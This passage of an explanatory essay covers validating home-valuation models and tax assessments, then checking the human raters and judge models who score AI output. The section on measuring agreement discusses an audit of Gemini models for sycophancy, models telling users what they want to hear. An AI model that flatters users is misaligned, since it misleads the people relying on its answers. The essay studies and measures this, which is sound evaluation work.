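If log values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and price noise has one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.26, or about −0.04. The ratio appears to fall by 2.6% each time the price doubles, even though every assessment is exactly right. Kotova and Zhang's estimates of price noise, 14.0% in a quiet county and 22.7% in a noisy one, would give slopes of about −0.07 and −0.17.

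*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* reports a negative slope in 98% of US counties between 2018 and 2023. Noise alone would make the slope negative everywhere, so that percentage is weak evidence of regressivity. A steep slope would be stronger evidence if the validator had an estimate of the county's price noise.

Ranking homes by assessed value instead of price creates the opposite error, because a home that the office overvalued then counts as expensive and has a high ratio. The PRB and VEI therefore rank homes by the average of the sale price and the assessed value, after dividing the assessed value by the median ratio. The two distortions cancel if the model's errors and the price noise are independent and equally large. For perfect assessments, averaging only halves the false slope, from −0.04 to −0.02. If the model's errors are larger than the price noise, averaging can hide real regressivity.

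Real regressivity also arises without ill intent. A model with no data on home interiors will value a run-down house and a renovated one at roughly the average for their size and street, overvaluing the first and undervaluing the second. *Fair Property Tax* shows that even the best possible predictor has this pattern when its data can't explain all the variation in prices.

An estimate of price noise lets the validator separate real regressivity from the part that noise creates. Suppose the measured slope of log ratio on log price is −0.10 and log prices have a variance of 0.26. The covariance between log ratio and log price is then −0.026. Price noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 accounts for −0.010 of this, which leaves −0.016. Dividing by the variance of true log values, 0.25, gives a corrected slope of −0.064, so price noise produced about a third of the apparent regressivity. This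 assumes the noise is unrelated to both the home's value and the model's error.

Comparisons between models on the same sales are safer, because independent noise adds the same amount to each model's covariance. This supports the main result of *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, even though the paper relies on sale prices. Giving simple models more property features changed both accuracy and regressivity significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding census data to existing assessments changed both significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

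More accurate assessments are not necessarily less regressive, though. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals mostly correct values that are too high, so they can make assessments more accurate on average while shifting the tax burden toward cheaper homes.

### Correcting regressivity in training

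*Fair Property Tax*, a collaboration with Cook County's tax office, tries to reduce regressivity by changing how the model learns. The researchers used 382,897 sales from 2016 to 2024, kept the newest tenth for testing, and tested again on 26,641 sales from 2025. The office's type of model, which combines many decision trees, was more accurate than a linear equation but more regressive, with a PRB of −0.091 against −0.016. Most of the regressivity came from the least valuable tenth of homes, which had a median ratio of 1.19 in the 2025 sales, while every other tenth was between 0.91 and 0.96.

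A model of this kind normally learns by minimizing its squared errors in log price. The paper's direct method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the covariance between those errors and log prices. This pushes estimates down for cheap homes and up for expensive ones when the model is regressive. The alternative, which the paper calls the surrogate, gives each sale a weight:

weight = 1 + ρ × (log price − average log price)²

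The developer chooses ρ. If ρ is 1, a home that sold for a quarter of the typical price counts 2.9 times as much as a typical home, which pushes the model to be more accurate at the extremes.

| Surrogate method | Newest tenth of 2016–2024 sales | 2025 sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRB without the correction | −0.088 | −0.103 |
| PRB with the correction | −0.045 | −0.062 |
| Increase in root-mean-square error of log price | 3.1% | 1.7% |

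The correction removed 49% of the measured bias in the first test and 39% in the second, where the PRB was still outside the recommended range. The model explained nearly the same share of the variation in dollar prices as before. Both methods also reduced regressivity in all eight other counties where the researchers tried them, again with larger errors in log price. Stretching the finished model's estimates away from their average worked about as well as a moderate direct penalty, so an office that can't retrain its model has a simple alternative. Cook County has added the direct method to its public software as an option.

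Both methods learn from sale prices, so they also correct for apparent regressivity that comes only from noise in those prices. *Fair Property Tax* acknowledges that zero covariance does not establish fairness, and it doesn't recommend a penalty strength. If price noise is 0.1 and the spread of log values is 0.5, a developer who increases the penalty until the measured slope is zero overcorrects. The true slope is then about +0.04, so a home worth twice as much as another has a ratio about 3% higher. The developer should instead stop at a measured slope of about −0.04.

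## Deciding whether the model may replace the appraiser, and monitoring it

To decide whether a model can replace appraisers, a lender needs to compare the model's error with theirs on the same homes. A model with a median error of 6% is an improvement if the appraisers' median error is 9%, but not if it is 4%. A lender that rejects the model for missing a fixed standard keeps using appraisers who may also miss it.

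A lender comparing the model with appraisers has to test both on the same homes. Suppose the model's error is 5% on routine homes and 12% on unusual ones, while the appraisers' errors are 4% and 9%. If the lender uses the model for routine homes and appraisers for unusual ones, it will record an error of 5% for the model and 9% for the appraisers, even though the appraisers are more accurate on both kinds of home.

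Two valuers can get equal scores on the same homes but differ in how often they value them too high or too low, and those errors rarely cost the same.

### Two valuers, two choices

Suppose a group of homes are all worth $400,000. The appraisers' values are too high on average but fairly consistent, while the model's are right on average but more scattered. The three errors listed for each valuer are equally likely.

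| | Appraisers | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 0%, +5%, +10% | −8%, 0%, +8% |
| Root-mean-square error | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Lender's average cost of errors, per loan | $400 | $320 |
| Average error in a yearly tax bill of $6,000 | $190 | $320 |

If the valuation of a $400,000 home is 1% too high, the lender will recover $4,000 less than it expects when it sells the home after a default. With a 2% chance of default, that costs $80 on average. A valuation that is 1% too low costs less, say $40, because a few borrowers go to another lender. The appraisers overvalue by 5% on average, which costs $400. The model is 8% too high a third of the time ($640), 8% too low a third of the time ($320), and accurate the rest of the time. Its errors cost $320 on average, so the lender should choose the model.

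A tax office has to raise a fixed sum. If the appraisers value every home 5% too high, the office sets a slightly lower tax rate and nobody's bill changes, so their bias does no harm. Errors matter only when they differ from home to home, and the appraisers' errors vary less than the model's. The appraisers' errors change two-thirds of the bills by $286, while the model's change two-thirds of them by $480. On accuracy alone, the tax office should choose the appraisers.

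Fees strengthen the lender's case for the model, since an appraisal costs $300 to $400 and a model estimate costs far less. They make the tax office's decision close. The appraisers reduce the average billing error by $130 a year, or $390 if the values stay in force for three years. An office that revalues every year would probably not pay $350 per home to reduce the error by $130. The fee is also an added expense, while a billing error moves money from one owner to another, so the office has to decide how much it would pay to keep a dollar of tax off the wrong bill.

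The validator will rarely know these costs well, so it should report the costs at which the better choice would change between the model and the appraisers. Before fees, using the appraisers is cheaper for the lender once a 1% undervaluation costs more than $70. For real homes, the validator has to estimate the errors using blind appraisals or the other methods that work without ground truth.

### Zillow Offers

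Test results from a random sample of homes apply only if the model will be used on similar homes. This condition fails when someone with information the model lacks can choose when to accept its valuation. Zillow had this problem with Zillow Offers, its program for buying homes directly from owners and reselling them, which it closed in 2021.

Suppose a company values 300 homes, each worth $400,000. A third of its estimates are 6% too low, a third are right and a third are 6% too high. It offers to buy each home for 2% less than its estimate. The owners know roughly what their homes would sell for, and will accept $388,000 or more for the convenience of a quick sale.

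| Estimate | Offer | Does the owner accept? | Company's result at resale, before costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $376,000 | $368,480 | No | |
| $400,000 | $392,000 | Yes | +$8,000 |
| $424,000 | $415,520 | Yes | −$15,520 |

The company would make an average of $8,000 per home if every owner accepted its offer, but it loses an average of $3,760 on the homes it actually buys. Although the model's estimates are unbiased across all 300 homes, they average 3% too high on the 200 that the company buys. If the company cuts its offers to 6% below the estimate, only the owners of the overvalued homes still accept. It then makes $1,440 on each home, which would not cover repairs and selling costs.

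A wrong forecast makes this much worse. If the company expects prices to rise by 4% before it resells and raises its offers accordingly, but prices stay flat, its average loss is about $20,000 per home. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), a study of property assessment, attributes Zillow's withdrawal to large losses when prices stopped rising as its model had predicted. The example can't show how much the owners' choices added to those losses. Zillow's published median error could not have revealed either problem, because it covered all homes that sold and ignored whether the estimates were too high or too low. A company in this business should track the mean signed error on the homes it buys.

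Lenders face a milder version of this problem. A homeowner who thinks one lender's AVM value is too low can apply to another lender that uses a different AVM. If both models are unbiased and have independent errors of 6%, the higher of the two values is 3.4% too high on average. Ordering an appraisal only when the borrower objects to the model's value has a similar effect, because few borrowers object to a value that is too high.

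### One assessment model in three places

Tax assessment gives the best evidence on what happens when a model replaces an existing process, because Cook County, Illinois, made the change in stages. Until 2018 the county valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township, then adjusted the results by hand without documenting the changes properly. A new assessor took office that year and later introduced a single model that combines many decision trees and uses much more detailed location data. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Values mostly stay fixed between reassessments.

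Liu measured regressivity as the slope of the log assessment ratio on the log sale price. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, which means that a home selling for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower. Comparing Chicago before and after 2021 would not be enough, since the pandemic was also changing prices. Liu therefore used a difference-in-differences design:

effect = change in Chicago's slope − change in the slope elsewhere over the same quarters

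The comparison areas were those where the new model was not yet in use. The calculation also removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered all ratios in a township at once, such as the reductions the county granted during the pandemic. It assumes that without the new model, Chicago's slope would have changed in the same way as the slopes in the comparison areas.

In 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, the new model reduced the steepness of Chicago's slope by 0.216, or about half. With it, a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 14% lower. Liu estimates that the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell 19.4% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner about $660 a year in tax if the whole change benefited that home. The average absolute error in Chicago fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The improvement was the same size after appeals, even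 though appeals favor owners of expensive homes.

These figures adjust for the share of Black and Hispanic residents in the neighborhood. Without that adjustment, the slope was −0.36 and the reduction was 0.19, again about half. The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the county introduced the model in only three areas. A test designed for so few groups gives a p-value of 0.03 with the adjustment and 0.08 without it. The timing is more persuasive, because the slope changed abruptly in the quarter when the new values took effect. When the same assessor reassessed the north in 2019 and the south in 2020 without the new model, the slope there changed by at most 0.05.

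Along with introducing the new model, the county in 2021 shifted whole groups of estimates toward recent sale prices and limited how far the estimate for a recently sold home could be from its sale price. The limit is a mild form of sales chasing. Chicago's values had a slope of −0.45 and an error of 40.0% in 2018, and a slope of −0.21 and an error of 28.0% in 2021. In 2024, after the county had dropped both steps, the slope was −0.29 and the error was 28.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

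Liu uses sale prices as the reference, and noise in those prices makes any assessment look somewhat regressive. The noise can't easily explain the improvement, since it was there both before and after, but it does mean that "half" may be an understatement. If noise accounts for −0.07 of the original slope, as it would in a county where prices have little noise, the new model removed about 60% of the remaining slope.

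The old regressions applied the same coefficients across a township, which pulled estimates toward the middle. As one would expect, the new model improved most at the extremes. Errors fell by 32% in cheap census tracts and 39% in expensive ones, but only 21% in between.

The racial result is harder to interpret. Among homes with the same price, those in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios before 2021, and the new model reduced this difference. Liu considers this fairer because the neighborhood's racial makeup matters less, but the change raised the relative tax bills of owners in those neighborhoods. The estimated reduction is imprecise, and similar changes followed other reassessments, including one that didn't use the new model.

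### Why the suburbs did not improve

The same office then used the same model in the suburbs.

| | Chicago, 2021 | North, 2022 | South, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope under the old values | −0.43 | About −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated change in slope | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Average absolute error before | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average absolute error after | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |

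The changes in the two suburbs can't be distinguished from zero. In the north there was little to fix, because the old values were already much more accurate than Chicago's. The south had been as regressive as Chicago in 2017, with a slope of −0.46, but by 2023 an earlier reassessment had already reduced its error from 35.7% to 26.7%, and changes in the market had removed some of its regressivity.

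Price changes alone can remove unfairness in assessments. In a hypothetical example, one home is worth $150,000 but assessed at $180,000, and another is worth $500,000 and correctly assessed. Their ratios of assessed value to market value are 1.20 and 1.00. Over the next few years the cheaper home gains 30% and the more expensive one 8%, so they are worth $195,000 and $540,000. With the assessments unchanged, both ratios are now about 0.92.

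In the south, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. The slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county reassessed any homes, and the 2020 reassessment added only 0.02. The part of the slope that comes from differences between neighborhoods went from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 in 2022.

Then the boom stalled, and in 2023 prices grew by 4% in the cheapest neighborhoods, compared with 6% in the most expensive ones. The new model valued each neighborhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, which was too high where growth had just stopped. A neighborhood that had been appreciating 10 percentage points a year faster than another got a ratio about 3.4% higher. In Chicago the fast-growing neighborhoods kept growing after the reassessment, so the same model left their values too low.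 Many of those neighborhoods were cheap, so the error made Chicago's assessments look less regressive.

Liu calls such changes fairness drift, a term from research on medical models. About half of the difference between Chicago and the south in the slope between neighborhoods came from the old values in place when the model was introduced, and the other half came from the new values. Liu is less certain why accuracy didn't improve in the south. In a reconstruction with the county's archived data, a flexible model matched or slightly beat a simple regression through 2022 but was 0.7 percentage points worse in 2023, when the trend broke. Those were Liu's own models, though, and the county's may have performed differently.

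A validator who had seen only the 2021 results from Chicago would have recommended the model to every tax office, but the 2023 results from the south alone would have made it look like a waste of money. Results can also differ when the same area is reassessed. When the county reassessed the north in 2025, again with the new model, the slope improved by 0.105.

### When to audit

Audits usually happen on a fixed schedule or after the model changes. Liu cites New York City, which requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms, and the EU's AI Act, which requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. An audit triggered by changes to the model would have missed the change in the southern suburbs between 2017 and 2020, when the slope changed by nearly a fifth although the assessments stayed the same.

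Liu suggests tracking the ratio of assessed value to sale price by market segment and starting a full audit when the segments diverge, but has not tested whether this works better than a fixed schedule. A rough calculation suggests it is practical. Suppose a county has 400 sales a quarter in its cheapest neighborhoods and 400 in its most expensive, and ratios within each group vary by 30%. The gap between the two average ratios has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the county starts an audit whenever the gap exceeds 5 points, chance alone will trigger one in about 2% of quarters. If cheap neighborhoods appreciate 10 points a year faster, the gap will reach 5 points after about six months, well before a three-year cycle ends. The groups should be fixed sets of neighborhoods, because grouping homes by sale price would let price noise distort the comparison.

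An audit of a reassessment should score the old and new values on the same sales. In the southern suburbs, the old values had a slope of −0.39 on the 2023 sales and the new ones had a slope of −0.43, so replacing the values did not help that year. Comparing the old values on 2017 sales with the new values on 2023 sales would have credited the model with the effects of changes in the market.

Once the model replaces the appraisers, a lender has no new appraisals to compare it with, so the lender should keep ordering blind appraisals for a random sample of loans. If appraisers' errors are about 12% and the model's about 6%, then 160 appraisals give an 80% chance of noticing that the model has drifted by 3%, provided the appraisers' own bias hasn't changed. At $350 each, those appraisals cost $56,000.

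### What US rules require

The federal AVM rule, in force since October 2025, requires some testing but leaves most of these choices to the lender. It applies when a mortgage lender, or a company that packages mortgages into securities, uses an AVM to value a borrower's main home for certain decisions. The lender needs policies and controls designed to:

1. ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
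2. stop anyone from tampering with the data;
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest;
4. test and review random samples of the estimates;
5. comply with nondiscrimination laws.

None of the five factors specifies a reference, a maximum error or a sample size. A lender could test its model against purchase appraisals, find close agreement and report a high level of confidence, even if the appraisers had followed the contract price and the model had learned from their appraisals. The fifth factor also leaves open whether a model should be unbiased relative to today's prices or to the prices homes would have without discrimination.

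The agencies left the details open so that lenders could adapt their controls to their size and risk and to changes in the technology. According to the Federal Register notice, some commenters on the draft wanted the rule to cover the companies that build AVMs, since lenders have no control over how the models work. Others asked for a body to set standards and an independent organization to test models against those standards. The agencies replied that such bodies could be useful and that lenders were free to work with them, but required neither. A lender that buys its AVM is therefore responsible for a model it may not be able to inspect, and should ask the vendor what data the model was trained on before choosing a reference.

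The rule also excludes AVMs that a lender uses only to monitor loans it has already made, because the credit decision is in the past. A bank could still underestimate its losses if such a model lagged behind falling prices.

The International Association of Assessing Officers' standard for tax offices is much more specific. It uses sale prices as the reference and gives ranges for acceptable results. A lender could follow the same format by writing down its reference, measures and limits before testing. Fixing the reference in advance matters because a model can fail a test against sale prices but pass it against appraisals, as in the example of the five invented homes.

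Fixed ranges are better for showing where a model needs work than for choosing between it and the process it would replace, because a model can fall outside a range and still be the better option. Cook County's type of model was still outside the association's recommended range for price-related bias in 2025, yet Liu's results suggest that returning to the old regressions would make Chicago's assessments worse.

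### New appraisal rules in 2026

Changes to appraisals also affect anyone who uses them as a reference. In the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026), the U.S. Congress told four federal housing agencies to make lenders of federally backed mortgages offer a procedure for reconsideration of value. A borrower who thinks the appraisal is wrong, perhaps because the appraiser overlooked a better comparable sale, can ask for a review or another appraisal. Senator Warnock's office had argued for this in *Appraisal Modernization Act* (2025), partly because the Federal Housing Administration had withdrawn its own guidance and other guidance didn't cover every lender.

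The act became law on July 11, 2026, without the president's signature, and the agencies still have to write the detailed rules. According to the Appraisal Institute's *New Law Enacted, Federal Updates and Market Trends Affecting Appraisers* (2026), the appraisers' association lobbied to leave those details to rulemaking because it considered the original bill's procedure unworkable.

Reconsideration can correct a harmful mistake, but it raises the average appraisal because borrowers seldom complain that an appraisal is too high. Suppose a third of appraisals are 10% too low, a third are right and a third are 10% too high. If reviews correct half of the low ones, the average appraisal ends up 1.7% too high. A validator should therefore keep both the first and the revised appraisal and compare the model with each. The same applies to second appraisals. The agencies' standards for these are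 supposed to discourage borrowers from shopping for a higher value, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026).

The act could eventually give outside validators far better data. The bill published by Senator Warnock's office (2025) would have created a public database of appraisals. The final act instead orders the Government Accountability Office to report within 240 days, by early March 2027, on whether such a database is feasible. The report must cover whether to include AVM estimates, appraisals going back to 2017 and links to public data on mortgage applications. A researcher with all of this data could compare appraisals with model estimates for the same homes across the country and see whether the results differ by the borrower's race. But most purchase appraisals would come from appraisers who had seen the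 contract price, so the researcher would still need some blind appraisals to find out whether the appraisal or the model's estimate was right.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also introduced a new appraisal standard on November 2, 2026. The home builders' association, NAHB (2026), says the standard will help appraisals reflect the full value of new construction. If it does, appraisals of new homes will rise relative to AVM estimates even if neither the homes nor the models change. A lender that monitors its model against appraisals should treat that date as a break in the data and, for new homes, compare the model's estimates with appraisals separately before and after it.

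## Checking the human raters who judge AI output

A company that builds a chatbot can't look up whether an answer was good, so it pays people, called raters, to score answers or choose between two of them. Raters do the job that appraisers do for homes. A validator who scores an AI system against their ratings treats their mistakes as correct. The system may make the same mistakes if its developer trained it on similar ratings.

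Suppose a user asks whether to repair or replace a ten-year-old car. One answer recommends a repair in two sentences, and the other takes a page to explain how to compare the costs. A rater told to "pick the better answer" first has to decide whether better means quicker to use or more complete. Similarly, an appraiser told only to "value this house" doesn't know whether the client wants market value or a lender's safe value.

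The comparison with appraisers has limits. Most houses eventually sell, so a validator can compare an old appraisal with a later price. Some AI output can be tested in a similar way, such as by checking whether a program runs or crashes. But an owner who asks an AI whether to repair or replace a car will never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Two raters who disagree about the AI's answers to that question can also both be right, whereas two appraisers who disagree about a house can't be once market value is defined.

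### Error and indeterminacy

Rating indeterminacy means that more than one rating of the same item is defensible under the instructions. For example, when raters compare two answers, one may prefer the shorter answer because the user seemed to be in a hurry, while another prefers the longer one, and neither has made an error. Overlooking a wrong figure in the longer answer would be an error, which the rater would correct on rereading.

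Datasets usually store one label per item, which hides the difference between known and uncertain answers. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) gives the example of a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its makers took the labels from a field guide and counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, without recording which ones those were. This was a sensible precaution for people who might eat the mushrooms, but a validator using these labels would mark a model wrong for calling one of the unknown mushrooms edible, even though nobody knew whether it was.

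The score also depends on how many categories the instructions define. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five and retrained the model, its accuracy was 92%. Which score is relevant depends on whether the people choosing a landing site need to distinguish all 14 types.

### Measuring agreement

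Since validators rarely know the right rating, they usually check how often raters agree. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, shows how to calculate agreement and how easily it misleads. The audit tested the models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A judge model, an AI model used in place of a human rater, scored 8,830 responses. Five people also rated 73 of these, about three raters per response. The table compares the judge model's verdicts with the human consensus on whether each response challenged the user or went along with them.

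| | Judge model: went along | Judge model: challenged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans: went along | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Humans: challenged | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Total | 6 | 67 | 73 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses with matching verdicts, here 70 of 73, or 95.9%. That looks excellent, but a judge model that answered "challenged" every time would have matched on 64 responses, or 88%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

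kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their observed proportions. Both would say "went along" in 9/73 × 6/73 = 1.0% of cases and "challenged" in 64/73 × 67/73 = 80.5%, for a total of 81.5%. Kappa is therefore (95.9 − 81.5) ÷ (100 − 81.5), or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge model that always returns "challenged" would score 0.

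The kappa of 0.78 depends heavily on the nine responses that the humans rated as going along. If the judge model had missed one more of them, kappa would have been 0.69. Keough gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.00.

### How a judge model can agree with a panel that disagrees

The human raters agreed with one another much less than the judge model agreed with their consensus. Kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.58. The average drops to 0.52 if it includes a pair that Keough left out because one rater gave the same label to all 18 responses both had rated.

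Both results can be true because a consensus is more reliable than its members. Suppose half of the responses are sycophantic, and each rater is right 88% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Two raters then agree, by both being right or both being wrong, 79% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58. The majority of three raters is right 96% of the time. A judge model as accurate as one rater would agree with that majority 85% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70, and one that is right 92% of the time would reach 0.77. So the 0.78 doesn't show that the judge model is much better than a person. For a fair comparison, the validator should also score each rater against the consensus of the others.

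The 0.78 also covers only the yes-or-no verdict. The raters scored how sycophantic each response was from 1 to 5, and the average kappa between two raters on those scores was 0.21. Ordinary kappa understates agreement on such scales because it counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. The judge model's scores correlated at only 0.23 with the panel's average scores. A judge model's agreement with people on verdicts therefore doesn't show that it can reliably tell whether a new model flatters users slightly less than the old one.

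The panel was also weak. Its members were Keough, three of Keough's relatives and one other person. They didn't know which model had written each response, but they weren't blind to the study's hypotheses. Keough therefore treats the human ratings as a consistency check. An earlier version of the paper reported an agreement of 0.71 among three raters, but Keough withdrew the figure because it can't be reproduced from the released data. It apparently came from 18 responses and excluded a fourth rater who agreed with nobody. Dropping such a rater raises the agreement figure without improving any rating, and may remove the only person who read the instructions carefully.

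### Where raters go wrong

Research proposals are harder to rate than flattery. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected human judgments to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

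Haste probably explains some of this. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus four minutes to discuss each one. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that ten minutes is too little time to form a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

The researchers' expertise also varied. Some rated proposals outside their specialty, and in 9% of the disagreements one rater didn't know about relevant earlier work. The researchers also reported how confident they were, and Baig and colleagues used these reports to filter the ratings.

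| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and filtering with raising agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone didn't raise it, so a validator who copies only that stage may gain nothing. Even among strongly confident raters, the increase from 59% to 68% could easily be chance, since each figure is based on only about 70 comparisons. Confidence seems to have become informative only after the discussions, perhaps because talking to a colleague showed some researchers how little they knew about a topic.

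Shared biases are more dangerous than haste or ignorance because hiring more raters doesn't average them out. In the Gemini audit, judge models tended to give longer responses higher sycophancy scores. The correlation was 0.18 overall and above 0.5 in two of the seven categories of prompt. The judge models may be biased toward seeing flattery in long answers, or the long answers may have contained more of it. A validator can test whether human raters favor length by padding a few hundred answers with sentences that add no information and choosing at random which version each rater sees. To test whether raters favor confidence, the validator can instead delete every "probably" and "I think" from one version.

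Raters can also share a reading of the instructions that the designer didn't intend. Keough's raters were supposed to score flattery and failure to refuse separately, but their two scores had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the judge model on the same responses. The raters apparently treated the two questions as nearly identical, and five more relatives might well have done the same. Three other judge models also more or less separated the questions, but that doesn't prove the raters wrong, since judge models can share a misreading too.

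A rater who sees a judge model's verdict before rating is like an appraiser who has seen the contract price. Suppose the judge model is right 75% of the time and a rater working alone is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 65% of cases. If the rater copies the verdict in 30% of cases, agreement rises to 75.5%, but the rater's accuracy falls to 78.5%. The validator would see the rise in agreement but not the loss of accuracy. Raters should therefore rate items before seeing the verdict. If the company wants to show the verdict first to save time, it can do so for a random half of the items and compare agreement between the halves. About 290 ratings in each half give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement of this size.

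*TASTE* guards against the human version of this problem by comparing each researcher's ratings only with those of researchers from the other pair, not with their discussion partner's. But the researchers knew that a model had written every proposal, which may have affected their ratings, and their scale defined 1 as a typical idea from a language model. In a separate trial, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to show whether knowing the author changes ratings, but a validator could test this by showing different raters the same proposals with different author labels.

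### Can models predict what experts prefer?

Baig and colleagues turned the ratings into a test by keeping pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. A model scores a point when it picks the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

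The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less certain than it appears from these figures, because four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. An unusual opinion about one of them can affect ten answers.

| | All 92 pairs | The 52 pairs without those four proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other researchers | 77% | 70% |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 62% |
| Gap | 17 points | 8 points |

With 52 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score alone is about 13 points.

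It isn't clear that any of the models can do the task. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, and the scores would have had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, close to the actual 5.1. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. But small changes to the test also move scores a lot. In the main version, the models had to predict a particular researcher's rating. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, rose from 56% to 62%.

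Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 54%. A single model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60%, so chance could explain a score slightly below 50%. A model that reliably scored well below 50% would be more interesting, because it would have to distinguish what the researchers cared about and choose the opposite.

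This could happen if models reward proposals for answering the question they were written for. The researchers and the models both had instructions to ignore this. Even so, on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, five leading models did 17 points better on average when the question was hidden. The difference was only about three pairs per model, but it suggests that the models and the researchers were partly rating different things.

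The human figure of 77% also does not always reflect one researcher's scores for both proposals. In 74 of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no researcher outside the original pair had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from the available researchers, so the two scores could come from different people, and checked which was higher. They left out seven pairs that produced only ties. The estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to keep any proposal from appearing too often, and other choices would have given figures from 70% to 82%.

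Two researchers supplied 38 and 27 of the 92 labels, so a model can do well by learning their habits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 66%, up from 59%, when it saw examples of the researchers' earlier ratings along with the instructions. In its written reasons, one model that saw such examples described a researcher as a conservative scorer who mostly gives 3s and dislikes synthetic data. Baig and colleagues considered learning raters' habits a shortcut and left the examples out of the main test.

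For 16 pairs, most of the other researchers who had an opinion rejected the label. On the 79 pairs with a clear majority, Fable 5 agrees with the labels about 63% of the time and with the majority about 60% of the time, so the choice of reference hardly affects the score of a model this weak. But a strong model that always sided with the majority would score only 80% against the labels, and its developer might waste months trying to fix the remaining 20%.

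A model had also influenced which proposals the researchers saw. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question and kept the 20 it rated highest, and an AI agent with some human guidance then chose three. If this filtering removed most of the proposals that a model can recognize as weak, the researchers were judging differences that Opus 4.6 had missed. Models may therefore be more useful for sorting a large, unfiltered set of proposals than their scores on *TASTE* suggest.

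### What low agreement can mean

The researchers' initial agreement rate of 53% has at least two possible explanations, which need different remedies. The first is that one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher identifies it 62% of the time. Two researchers would then agree in 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of cases. The second is that nobody makes mistakes, but 62% of researchers care most about a project's importance and 38% about its feasibility, and in every pair one proposal is more important and the other more feasible. Two researchers would again agree 53% of the time.

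If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, adding raters helps, and the majority of 25 would be right about 89% of the time. If they disagree because they hold different values, the majority only shows which value is more common, and a model that disagrees with it has not necessarily made an error.

Asking raters to judge the same pair again helps to distinguish careless mistakes from stable values. If a researcher repeated a rating a month later without seeing the first one, the two would agree almost always if they reflected stable values, but only about 53% of the time if they were careless mistakes. Raters who lack relevant facts also give stable ratings, so the validator should then give them those facts and see whether they change their minds.

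The recorded discussions in *TASTE* give a rough idea of how common each cause of disagreement was. A model, Fable 5, sorted 129 disagreements by their main reason, so the shares depend on its interpretation of the transcripts.

| Reason for disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
| The text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 11% | Clearer text and instructions |
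| One researcher didn't know earlier work | 9% | Raters who know the subject |
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work | 23% | Running the experiment |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Weights set in the instructions |
| Other | 19% | |

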